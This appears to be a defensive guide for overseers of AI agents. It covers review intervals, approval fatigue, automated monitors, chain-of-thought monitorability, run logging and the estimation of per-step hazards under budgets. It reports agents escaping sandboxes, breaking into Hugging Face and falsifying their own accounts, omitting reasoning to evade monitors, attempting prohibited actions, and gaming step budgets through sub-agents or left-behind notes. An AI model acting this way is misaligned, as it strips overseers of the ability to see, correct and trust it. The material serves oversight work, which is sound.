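If a review takes 10 minutes, the agent makes 0.05 errors an hour, and each hour of lost work takes an hour to redo, the best interval between reviews is 2.6 hours. The table shows the time spent on review and rework for each hour of the agent's work.

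| Interval | Reviewing | Rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 2.6 hours | 3.8 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 4 hours | 2.5 minutes | 6 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 8 hours | 1.3 minutes | 12 minutes | 13.3 minutes |

Rough estimates are good enough for this rule. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total by only 25%, and an overseer whose estimate of the error rate is off by a factor of four gets an interval that is off by a factor of two. But *c* and *D* have to be in the same unit. If an hour of the agent's rework costs a tenth as much as an hour of the reviewer's time, *D* is 0.1 and the best interval is 8.2 hours.

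Reviewers also miss errors. If each review catches only half of the errors present, an error survives one review on average, and the agent builds on it for an average of 1.5 intervals instead of half of one. The best interval then falls to 1.5 hours. This assumes that each later review also has a 50% chance of catching the error, which is optimistic if the log doesn't show it.

A longer interval also leaves more to read at each review. If a review takes five minutes plus two minutes for each hour of work, the overseer can't reduce the total reading time by spacing the reviews differently. Only the fixed five minutes belong in the formula, though the whole review time counts when deciding how many reviewers to employ.

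Engineers have long calculated inspection intervals for railway tracks and factories in a similar way. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a trip. People who found a mistake in the result usually went through the agent's history from the beginning to locate it, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. The researchers then built a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time, including the time spent locating mistakes and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

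That is good evidence for having checkpoints but weaker evidence for any particular spacing, because the comparison was with a single check at the end. The comparison also measured time rather than harm, so an overseer mainly concerned with harm may want reviews much closer together than the interval that takes the least time.

### How many reviewers this takes

If 50 agents each pause for review every 30 minutes, they need 100 reviews an hour. At 10 minutes each, that is 1,000 minutes of reviewing an hour, which takes about 17 reviewers working at once. Covering nights and weekends would take about 70 people on 40-hour weeks. If the agents paused every 2.6 hours instead, they would need three or four reviewers at a time.

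Even 17 reviewers would be busy 98% of the time, so whenever several agents paused at once, some would have to wait. The delay is harmless if the agents stay paused, but it pressures reviewers to hurry.

An organisation that already has its reviewers can calculate how many agents they can supervise. Two people doing 10-minute reviews can check 12 runs an hour, which allows each of 50 agents a review about every four hours. If the risk calls for a review every 30 minutes, those two people can supervise six agents. The other 44 should wait, or do work that needs less supervision. Extending the interval to four hours would keep all 50 running, but they would do eight times as much work between reviews as the overseer meant to allow.

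### Actions that need approval first

The spacing rule assumes that a mistake gets worse the longer it goes unnoticed, but a payment to the wrong account does all its damage at once. If the agent causes irreversible losses at a rate of μ per hour, each costing *L*, the cost per hour rises by μ*L*. That term doesn't contain *T*, so the formula gives the same interval whether *L* is $10 or $10 million. A review after the action can't prevent such a loss, so a person has to approve the action beforehand.

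Requiring human approval for irreversible actions is practical if those actions are rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took. If 50 agents each take one step a minute, that means 24 approvals an hour, compared with 3,000 if a person had to approve every step. One reviewer spending two minutes on each approval could just about keep up. However, the estimate comes from an AI model's reading of individual tool calls, and an agent that answers customers' e-mail will take a much higher share of irreversible actions.

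Human review can let a person change an action as well as approve it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two arrangements in Amazon's agent platform. In one, the user confirms the proposed action. In the other, the agent hands control back, and the user can change the details or add information before anything happens. The second suits a legitimate payment whose amount might be wrong.

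The harness must then carry out exactly what the person approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user saw. Blanket approvals cause a related problem. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, some coding tools let a user approve an action once or for the whole session. A user who approves "send e-mail" for the session removes the checkpoint from every later e-mail in that session.

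### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that ordinary practice is far from regular checkpoints. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. For Claude Code, it measured how long the agent worked after a user's message before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Anthropic calls this period a turn, though it can include many passes through the agent's loop.

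The median stretch lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened slightly. The growth was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were also becoming more trusting or more ambitious. Anthropic suggests that the later fall may have happened because the number of users had doubled and people had gone back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

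As users gain experience, they require approval less often and interrupt the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of stretches, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

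That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code requires approvals by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people finding the setting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The study doesn't record whether interruptions prevented harm, so it can't show which way of supervising is safer.

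The agent also created its own checkpoints. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons it stopped:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
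| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Such questions are useful, but they can't replace planned checkpoints because an agent asks only when it recognises that it is unsure. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

On the public API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have human involvement, and 80% had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true involvement figures are probably lower.

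Later data suggests that the longest runs get little human attention. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, analysed Claude Code use up to late April 2026 at companies that supply jellyfishresearch with their data. The longest 0.1% of sessions, each of which can include several stretches, lasted at least 94 minutes. In 83% of the longest 0.1% of stretches, a person was active for no more than 30% of the time. This is partly because a stretch, by definition, ends when a person types something. Some of the agents were also mostly waiting. One ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish.

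Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to notice a problem and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. The data fit that advice for software, where people can test an agent's work before releasing it. Anthropic notes that the move away from approving every action may be slower in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Testing whether people are in a position to intervene also requires a number, such as a checkpoint interval.

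### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is when people who face many approval requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also accept 93% if that many were harmless.

Reports of actual damage are more informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. The reports can't be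 used to estimate how often fatigue leads to damage, since nobody reports sessions that went well, but they show that vague requests are a problem even for people who read them.

Describing an action's effect, such as "deletes 340 files, 12 of which have no backup", makes an approval request less vague, and asking less often reduces reviewer fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two systems guarding the same coding agent. One requests approval five times and the other hundreds of times, and by the three-hundredth request the reviewer approves a malicious action without reading it. This is a thought experiment, but invented numbers can show how fewer requests could stop more harm. Suppose the first system sends the reviewer 60% of the harmful actions and the reviewer rejects 90% of those, which stops 54% of the harm. If the second sends every harmful action but the tired reviewer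 rejects only 30%, it stops 30%.

Practitioners may keep approving requests out of habit, but *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that they may also be tired or under pressure to deliver, and that their approvals shouldn't count as a sign of growing trust. An operator who loosens an agent's permissions because users have approved the last 500 requests may be mistaking the users' exhaustion for evidence that the agent is safe. Someone could also tire reviewers on purpose. The Singapore Consensus describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

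Some tools replace most approvals with review by a second model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who analysed 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between repeated approval and automated review they can't inspect. Claude Code's automatic mode uses automated review. In Anthropic's tests, its reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real cases of the agent overstepping. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the model usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

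The tool prompts the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This seems a good use of a person's attention, because a request that follows repeated refusals is much more likely to matter than yet another routine one. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with this mode for high-stakes systems.

### Reading a long run

Unlike someone approving one action, a reviewer at a checkpoint must work out from a log of perhaps hundreds of steps whether the work is sound and within its limits. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many faults people find in such logs, so the 50% in the spacing example is a guess.

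The closest evidence, from research on supervising agents, is discouraging. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that watching an agent in real time can reveal mistakes early but is often too demanding for people to keep up. They have to pursue their own goal while judging whether the agent's steps are correct and safe and anticipating their consequences. Early studies of coding agents suggest that people mostly rely on quick, automatic judgement instead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites one study in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them, and another in which supervising an agent on a screen narrowed people's attention and tired them.

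Long logs are also hard to review because a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a step is harmful by looking at it alone. Sending a summary to a client is fine unless, 150 steps earlier, the agent read a file belonging to the client's competitor. A reviewer who reads only the last 40 steps will miss this. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study read from the beginning, which works for runs of about 30 steps but not for runs of thousands.

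An operator can estimate the catch rate by planting known faults in copies of old logs and mixing those copies with the real logs reviewers receive. If reviewers find 10 out of 20 faults, the true rate is probably between 30% and 70%, which is precise enough for the spacing rule. A low rate is a reason to change what reviewers see before scheduling more reviews. A list of files changed, messages sent and permissions refused since the last checkpoint takes a few minutes to read, and the harness can produce it without relying on the agent's account.

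### Pausing when something happens

A fixed checkpoint can come too late to stop an agent that is doing something wrong. The alternative is a monitor that watches the run and calls in a human reviewer when the run looks dangerous.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, tried to warn of harm before it happens. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It combines these into one of five levels, from "safe" to "violated". The researchers used recorded runs to estimate how often agents move from each level to each of the others in one step, then used these rates to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps. When that chance exceeds a threshold, the monitor can block the action or pause the run.

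The researchers ran an agent 357 times on 40 simulated office and computing tasks. In a test on 72 of the runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the type of task predicts violations almost as well. Agents committed violations in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only six of the 157 system administration and debugging runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without watching the agent, would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs.

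The definition of a violation was also crude. It counted any e-mail sent after the agent had read sensitive data, even if the e-mail contained none of it. The monitor tracked the agent with the same kind of rule, so it had an advantage over the language model, which had to judge without knowing the rule. The most useful finding for an overseer is therefore that risk depends heavily on the task. An agent that reads confidential files and writes to outsiders needs a checkpoint before each message, while one that debugs code in a sandbox can go much longer without one.

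False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary work, where violations are rare. If 1% of runs led to a violation, a monitor with these error rates would raise about 126 alarms in 1,000 runs, and only nine or ten of them would be real. At six steps a minute, the 3.7 steps of warning last only 37 seconds, so the harness has to pause the agent before calling the person.

#### OpenAI's monitor and its 30-minute rule

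OpenAI built a monitor of this kind for the persistent internal model that had evaded its sandbox. It tracks the whole run because the model had broken rules through steps that each looked acceptable. If it flags a possible attempt to get around a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can review the run and let it continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, many of the model's programs had hung, and the model issued a command to kill every program it was allowed to. The command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI published no detection or false-alarm rates. OpenAI lets the user decide whether to resume, and the user usually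 wants the work finished.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set time limits for the people who respond to alerts. Its monitors, which read agents' reasoning as well as their actions, should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

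The most valuable part of this rule is that doubt leads to a pause. In June, the staff on call looked at an alert about the same kind of activity and let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have needed to show that the alert was false. But the two periods can add up to an hour, in which an agent taking six steps a minute takes 360 steps. Pausing at once and investigating afterwards would prevent those steps, and agents would lose little time if false alarms are rare. With one false alarm per 100 hours of work and a 30-minute pause each time, they would lose 0.5% of their time. OpenAI is also developing a way to end test runs automatically when nobody answers a page, which operators without night staff need most.

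#### Using both

A monitor allows fixed checkpoints to be further apart. If it catches 80% of errors immediately, the rate of errors left for the checkpoints falls by a factor of five, from 0.05 to 0.01 an hour, but the best interval only slightly more than doubles, from 2.6 hours to 5.8. Even that increase assumes that the errors the monitor misses are no worse than those it catches. They could easily be worse if they include cases in which the agent was avoiding the monitor.

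### Checking a plan before it runs

Reading an agent's plan beforehand cannot always replace supervising the run, even when the plan is a program. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that if programs can run without a time limit, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever do something forbidden. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and delete a database if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which is a famous conjecture in mathematics. Running it for a year without incident would not prove it safe, because it could still find such a number later.

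With a time limit of an hour, a reviewer can always find out whether a program will delete a database by running it for an hour on a copy. Without a limit, there may be no way to find out whether it ever will. This benefit of a budget is separate from any reduction in the number of chances for harm.

However, any checker that is always right must take about as long as running the program to its time limit, apart from a constant factor. Suppose a checker needed only ten minutes. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, deletes the database if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". The program would still have 50 minutes left to act on the verdict, so the checker would be wrong either way.

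The theorem concerns the worst case. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, a short test usually gave the right answer. Most scripts that agents write are also much easier to read than a program designed to be hard to understand. A quick check can also be safe if the reviewer is allowed to answer "don't know". The reviewer can limit approval to plans simple enough to judge, such as a script that reads 40 invoices and writes 40 corrections to a separate folder, and send the others back to be simplified.

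An agent is harder to judge beforehand than a program because its next step depends on what it finds and partly on chance. Two runs from the same instructions can differ, so a harmless trial run doesn't guarantee that the real run will be harmless. It's safer to let the agent work on a copy, have a person review the result, and then install that same result.

### When agents write down less of their reasoning

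Reviewers and monitors often rely on an agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. An agent about to use a stolen password may say so there, even if the command alone looks ordinary. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, concludes that chain of thought is becoming less dependable and that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

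One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model the institute had tested before could solve problems that take about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and reached a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

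Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. Models may also omit things without being told to. The Stack reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes shorter reasoning that often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

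Monitors that see only actions can miss escapes too. In the institute's weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so making a sandbox harder to leave also makes an attempt easier to notice.

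More frequent reviews don't catch errors that leave no trace in the log. If reviewers could never see half of the errors, the spacing rule would give longer intervals, 3.7 hours instead of 2.6, because each review would have less to find. The overseer has to catch the invisible half by checking what the agent changed. For the invoicing repair, a reviewer can run last month's orders through the old and new versions of the program and look at every invoice that differs. This check works just as well if the agent wrote nothing about its reasoning.

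## Checking from the logs whether the budget works

An overseer sets the first budget partly by guesswork, because nobody has yet measured the hazards of that agent on that work. The agent's runs can supply these measurements if the harness records enough about them, which requires more than a count of finished and unfinished runs.

### What each run must record

Bouke proposes a minimum record with one row for each step. The harness should write it, because an agent may falsify its own account, as some did during the Hugging Face attack. For the invoicing repair, the record of one run might contain the following:

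| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Task, model and related runs | Invoicing repair, second of three runs on the same fault |
| Unit | One tool call |
| Budget and any changes to it | 200, raised to 240 at step 190 |
| Whether the agent knew the budget | Told at the start, no running balance |
| Whether the task was possible within the permissions | Yes |
| Out-of-scope attempts | Steps 61 and 62, payroll database, both blocked |
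| Attempts to stop | Step 150, request ignored by the harness |
| Ending | Exhaustion at step 240 |

The log should record each run's ending as a completion, a safe stop, an out-of-scope effect or exhaustion of the budget, with a separate label for runs that a monitor or a person stopped. In the calculations, a run ends at its first out-of-scope effect, even if the agent continues. The log should keep later events separately.

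Blocked attempts matter because they show what the agent would do if the permissions failed. In one study that Bouke cites, agents attempted a prohibited action in 82% of runs and carried it out in 41%. A log that recorded only effects would have missed half of the runs in which an agent tried.

Budgets also change during runs, and a log that holds only the original figure will mislead anyone who analyses it. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes a log format that records each change to a limit with the new value, the time, the person responsible and, optionally, the reason. The institute's software can also measure working time, which excludes waits such as those for a person's approval. Working time doesn't include what background programs do during a wait, so UK AISI advises setting a clock limit as well. A log should include both working time and clock time.

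### What published evaluations leave out

Few published evaluations keep such a record. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. Of these, 79 did not separate running out of budget from failure, 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget, and 58 did not record safe stops at all. Only 11 fully separated blocked attempts from successful ones. The evaluations used 17 units, from tool calls to minutes, and a hazard per tool call can't be compared with a hazard per minute.

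None of the 102 studies recorded everything needed to estimate all the hazards. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), the study whose 840 runs contained no unauthorised tool call, came closest. It counted turns, separated exhaustion from failure, and recorded both blocked and successful attempts. It did not record safe stops, although each of its 14 office jobs included one item that the agent could not complete within the rules and had to set aside.

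The exact counts are uncertain. In a second check of 30 evaluations, the two readings agreed on the unit in only half of them, partly because papers used turns, tool calls and runs interchangeably. Bouke also counted evaluations that didn't mention exhaustion as not separating it from failure. But even if every doubtful answer counted in the evaluations' favour, none would have a complete record.

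With published records this incomplete, an overseer needs the logs of the agent in use.

### Estimating the hazard when some runs are cut off

Suppose an operator has logs of 100 runs, each with a budget of 30 steps. The table divides each run into blocks of ten steps. The hazard in each block is the number of out-of-scope effects divided by the number of runs still going when the block began.

| Steps | Runs still going | Completed | Stopped safely | Out-of-scope effect | Hazard per block |
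|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 40 | 5 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 11–20 | 54 | 20 | 6 | 2 | 3.7% |
| 21–30 | 26 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7.7% |

The harness cut off the remaining 14 runs at step 30. Overall, 5% of runs caused an out-of-scope effect, but the hazard rose almost eightfold from the first block to the last, where it reached 7.7%. If the operator gave those 14 runs ten more steps and the hazard stayed at 7.7%, they would cause about one more out-of-scope effect (14 × 7.7% ≈ 1.1). At the last block's completion rate, about three of them would finish.

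A run that the harness cuts off still provides information about the steps it took. Statisticians call such a run censored, meaning that it would have ended at some unknown point after the cut-off. Suppose the operator has another 100 runs on similar tasks with a budget of ten steps. One run caused an effect, and 54 were still going when the harness stopped them. Pooling the two sets gives 6 effects in 200 runs, or 3%, which isn't the risk under either budget.

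The operator should instead count each run only in the blocks it was allowed to enter. All 200 runs count in the first block, where the hazard is 2/200, or 1%. Only the runs with the larger budget count in the later blocks. The operator then multiplies each hazard by the share of runs that would reach that block:

risk over 30 steps = 100% × 1% + 54% × 3.7% + 26% × 7.7% = 5%

Statistical software offers this method as the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which Bouke recommends.

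Completed runs need different treatment, because a completed run can no longer cause harm. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* describes the same problem in studies of artificial hips. A patient who dies can't later need a replacement implant, so an analyst who treats deaths as censored overestimates how many implants will need replacing. If the operator in the example treated completions and safe stops as censored, the estimated risk would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.963 × 0.923, or 12% instead of 5%, because the calculation would assume that the agent never finished or stopped safely.

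The method also requires that the cut-off not depend on how the run was going. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) make this assumption in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* when they score agents' predictions of success. They note that a fixed budget of steps or computation satisfies it, but a monitor that stops runs likely to fail does not. Suppose a reviewer had looked at the 54 runs at step 10 and stopped the ten most suspicious, including the two that were about to cause an effect. The log would show no effects in the second block. An operator who treated those ten runs as ordinary cut-offs would conclude that the agent didn't need the reviewer to be safe.

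Even a fixed budget can cause this problem if it uses a different unit from the analysis. An agent that is going in circles may write more text at each step and so reach a $10 limit in fewer steps. Too few of these runs would then remain at later steps, and the estimated hazard there would be too low.

### Whether the run or the task is more dangerous

The hazard in the table could rise even if agents don't become more dangerous as they work, because impossible tasks may make up a growing share of the runs still going. Suppose 20 of the 100 tasks are impossible. Runs on those tasks have a constant 10% chance of causing an effect in each block and end only when they cause one, while runs on the other 80 never cause one. If the same numbers of runs reach each block as in the table, about 16 of the 26 runs in the third block are on impossible tasks, and the overall hazard rises from 2% in the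 first block to 6.2% in the third.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the hazard rises during a run, ending the run and starting a new one lowers it again. If the tasks cause the hazard, a new run on the same task is as dangerous as the old one, and the operator should check whether tasks are possible before assigning them.

Giving runs random budgets of 10, 20 or 30 steps can't by itself decide between the explanations, because under either one, runs with larger budgets cause more effects and those that last longest show the highest hazard. Repeating the same tasks works better, as Zhao found for ordinary failures. The operator could take the 26 tasks that reached the third block and run each one ten more times from the start, for ten steps, in a copy of the environment. These 260 runs should cause about three effects if the hazard rises during a run, or about 16 if the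 higher hazard comes from the tasks themselves.

Operators often give harder tasks more steps, so a simple comparison of large and small budgets also compares hard tasks with easy ones. Assigning budgets at random removes that difference. It also captures any change in behaviour when agents know their limit. Bouke proposes testing several budgets, each hidden in some runs and disclosed in others, then checking whether the fitted hazards predict the results at a budget left out of the fit.

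The comparison should cover every run that started, not just those that reached a given step. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) shows why with an invented trial of a cancer drug. The drug halves the hazard of death or relapse in patients with one type of tumour and does nothing for the rest. It seems to work better every year, even though its effect on each type stays the same, because the patients it can't help die or relapse sooner and leave the comparison. Random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start. Likewise, an operator who compares only the runs that reached step 20 under two budgets may be comparing different kinds of task.

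If the budget is hidden and the tasks are similar, the table shows what smaller budgets would have done. A limit of 10 steps would have given 40 completions and one effect, and a limit of 20 would have given 60 and three. The actual limit of 30 gave 66 and five, so the last ten steps added six completions and two effects. An overseer who tolerates a 3% risk should choose 20 steps, whichever explanation is right.

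Some runs have to continue past the usual limit to show what happens beyond it. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) describes continuing a task after the user's own run has ended, up to a cut-off that doesn't depend on when the event of interest would occur. It also caps the average extra cost per task. An operator studying harm should continue the runs in a copy of the environment.

### How many runs a rare event takes

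Five effects are too few to establish that the hazard rose. With two effects in 26 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the hazard in the last block is about 1% to 25%. If the first and last blocks had the same hazard, at least two of their three effects would still fall in the last block about 11% of the time.

There may still be a small risk when a log contains no effects, as with the 840 runs that had no unauthorised tool call. If the true rate is about 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no effects in *n* runs is 5%, so 600 runs without an effect show only that the rate is probably below 0.5%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

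The earlier hazard of 0.02% per step gave a budget of 25 steps for a tolerance of 0.5%. Confirming that this budget meets the tolerance would take 600 full-length runs without an effect. One effect among the 600 would raise the upper bound to about 0.8%, and the operator would need about 950 runs in total, with no second effect, to bring it back to 0.5%. A tolerance of 0.01% would take 30,000 clean runs, which few operators will have before they must decide. For harms that rare, it's more practical to count blocked attempts, which are more common, and to test the permissions directly.

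*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Each question applies to agents:

- If reviewers notice only half of the out-of-scope effects, 600 apparently clean runs give a bound of 1%, not 0.5%.
- If only 60 of the 600 runs went past step 100, the bound for harm after that point is 5%.
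- If the 600 runs covered only six tasks, they say little about a seventh. Bouke recommends treating runs that share a task or a communication channel as a group when calculating the uncertainty.

### A study of premature claims

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* applied these methods to a large dataset of 84,540 trials with eight models. It adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or claimed the smaller reward, which ended the run. The paper treated agents that waited to the end as censored.

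Agents claimed early in 14,025 runs, about one in six. The risk was much higher at the first step, when 6.2% claimed, than afterward, when the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step. A constant hazard fitted to the total would be about 1% per step, which is far too low for the first step and too high for the rest.

The average also hid differences between models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 mostly claimed at the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late. If claiming were harmful, a shorter budget would do little to stop it in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1, but would prevent the late peak in Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small.

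An earlier result from one model also generalized poorly to other models. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran 19,200 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*. Requiring the agent to question itself before deciding raised the odds of a claim at each step by 42%. Across the eight models, the increase was 10%.

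The agents were allowed to claim a marshmallow, and doing so harmed nobody, so these hazards don't measure how often agents overstep their permissions. The instructions also had a large effect, since telling an agent that it was a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of a claim by almost nine. The runs could end early in only one way, whereas an overseer has to track several kinds of early ending at once.

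### Signs that a budget needs changing

A budget is probably too tight if many runs use it up while runs in its last block are still completing at a good rate. Another sign is a cluster of completions just before the limit, especially if those runs fail their checks more often than runs that finished earlier, because the agent may be rushing. Before raising the limit, the operator should continue some of the runs that ran out in a copy and see how many finish. If few do, the problem is the tasks or the agent.

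A budget is too loose if its last steps add more risk than the finished work is worth, even when the total risk looks acceptable. Blocked attempts often give an earlier warning than the effects of an agent's actions. Bouke cites a study of coding agents under strict permissions in which 33% of 2,051 trials included a blocked action, and agents often kept going until they timed out or produced a wrong solution. If a log shows many runs like that, limiting the steps allowed after a block would reduce risk more than slightly cutting the whole budget. If reviewers keep finding errors that are hundreds of steps old, the checkpoints are too far apart.

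Safe stops can be misleading too, because an agent may stop after a certain number of steps rather than because it recognises that it is stuck. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested for this by asking agents to judge their evidence at each decision, then comparing how often they stopped after different judgements at the same point in a run. An agent that stops based only on the number of steps would score zero. Every model scored close to zero (the upper confidence limits were below 0.06) when it had no help or only a reminder of its budget. If an operator's agent does the same, raising the limit may only delay its stops.

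When an agent games its budget, the counter doesn't match other evidence. After an operator cuts a step limit, the agent may write longer scripts and change the same number of records in fewer steps. The supplier's bill may exceed the metered tokens, or files may change after the run has ended. A new run may begin by reading notes left by one that used up its budget, or an agent may start sub-agents whenever its own budget is nearly used up. Longer scripts may just be more efficient, in which case the operator should count the changed records instead of forbidding the scripts.

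The operator should decide in advance which results would change the budget, such as a second out-of-scope effect within 950 runs. Otherwise it is easy to explain away each incident. Any change to the budget, the model or the tools should start a new table, because clean runs with the old model don't count towards the 600 needed for the new one.
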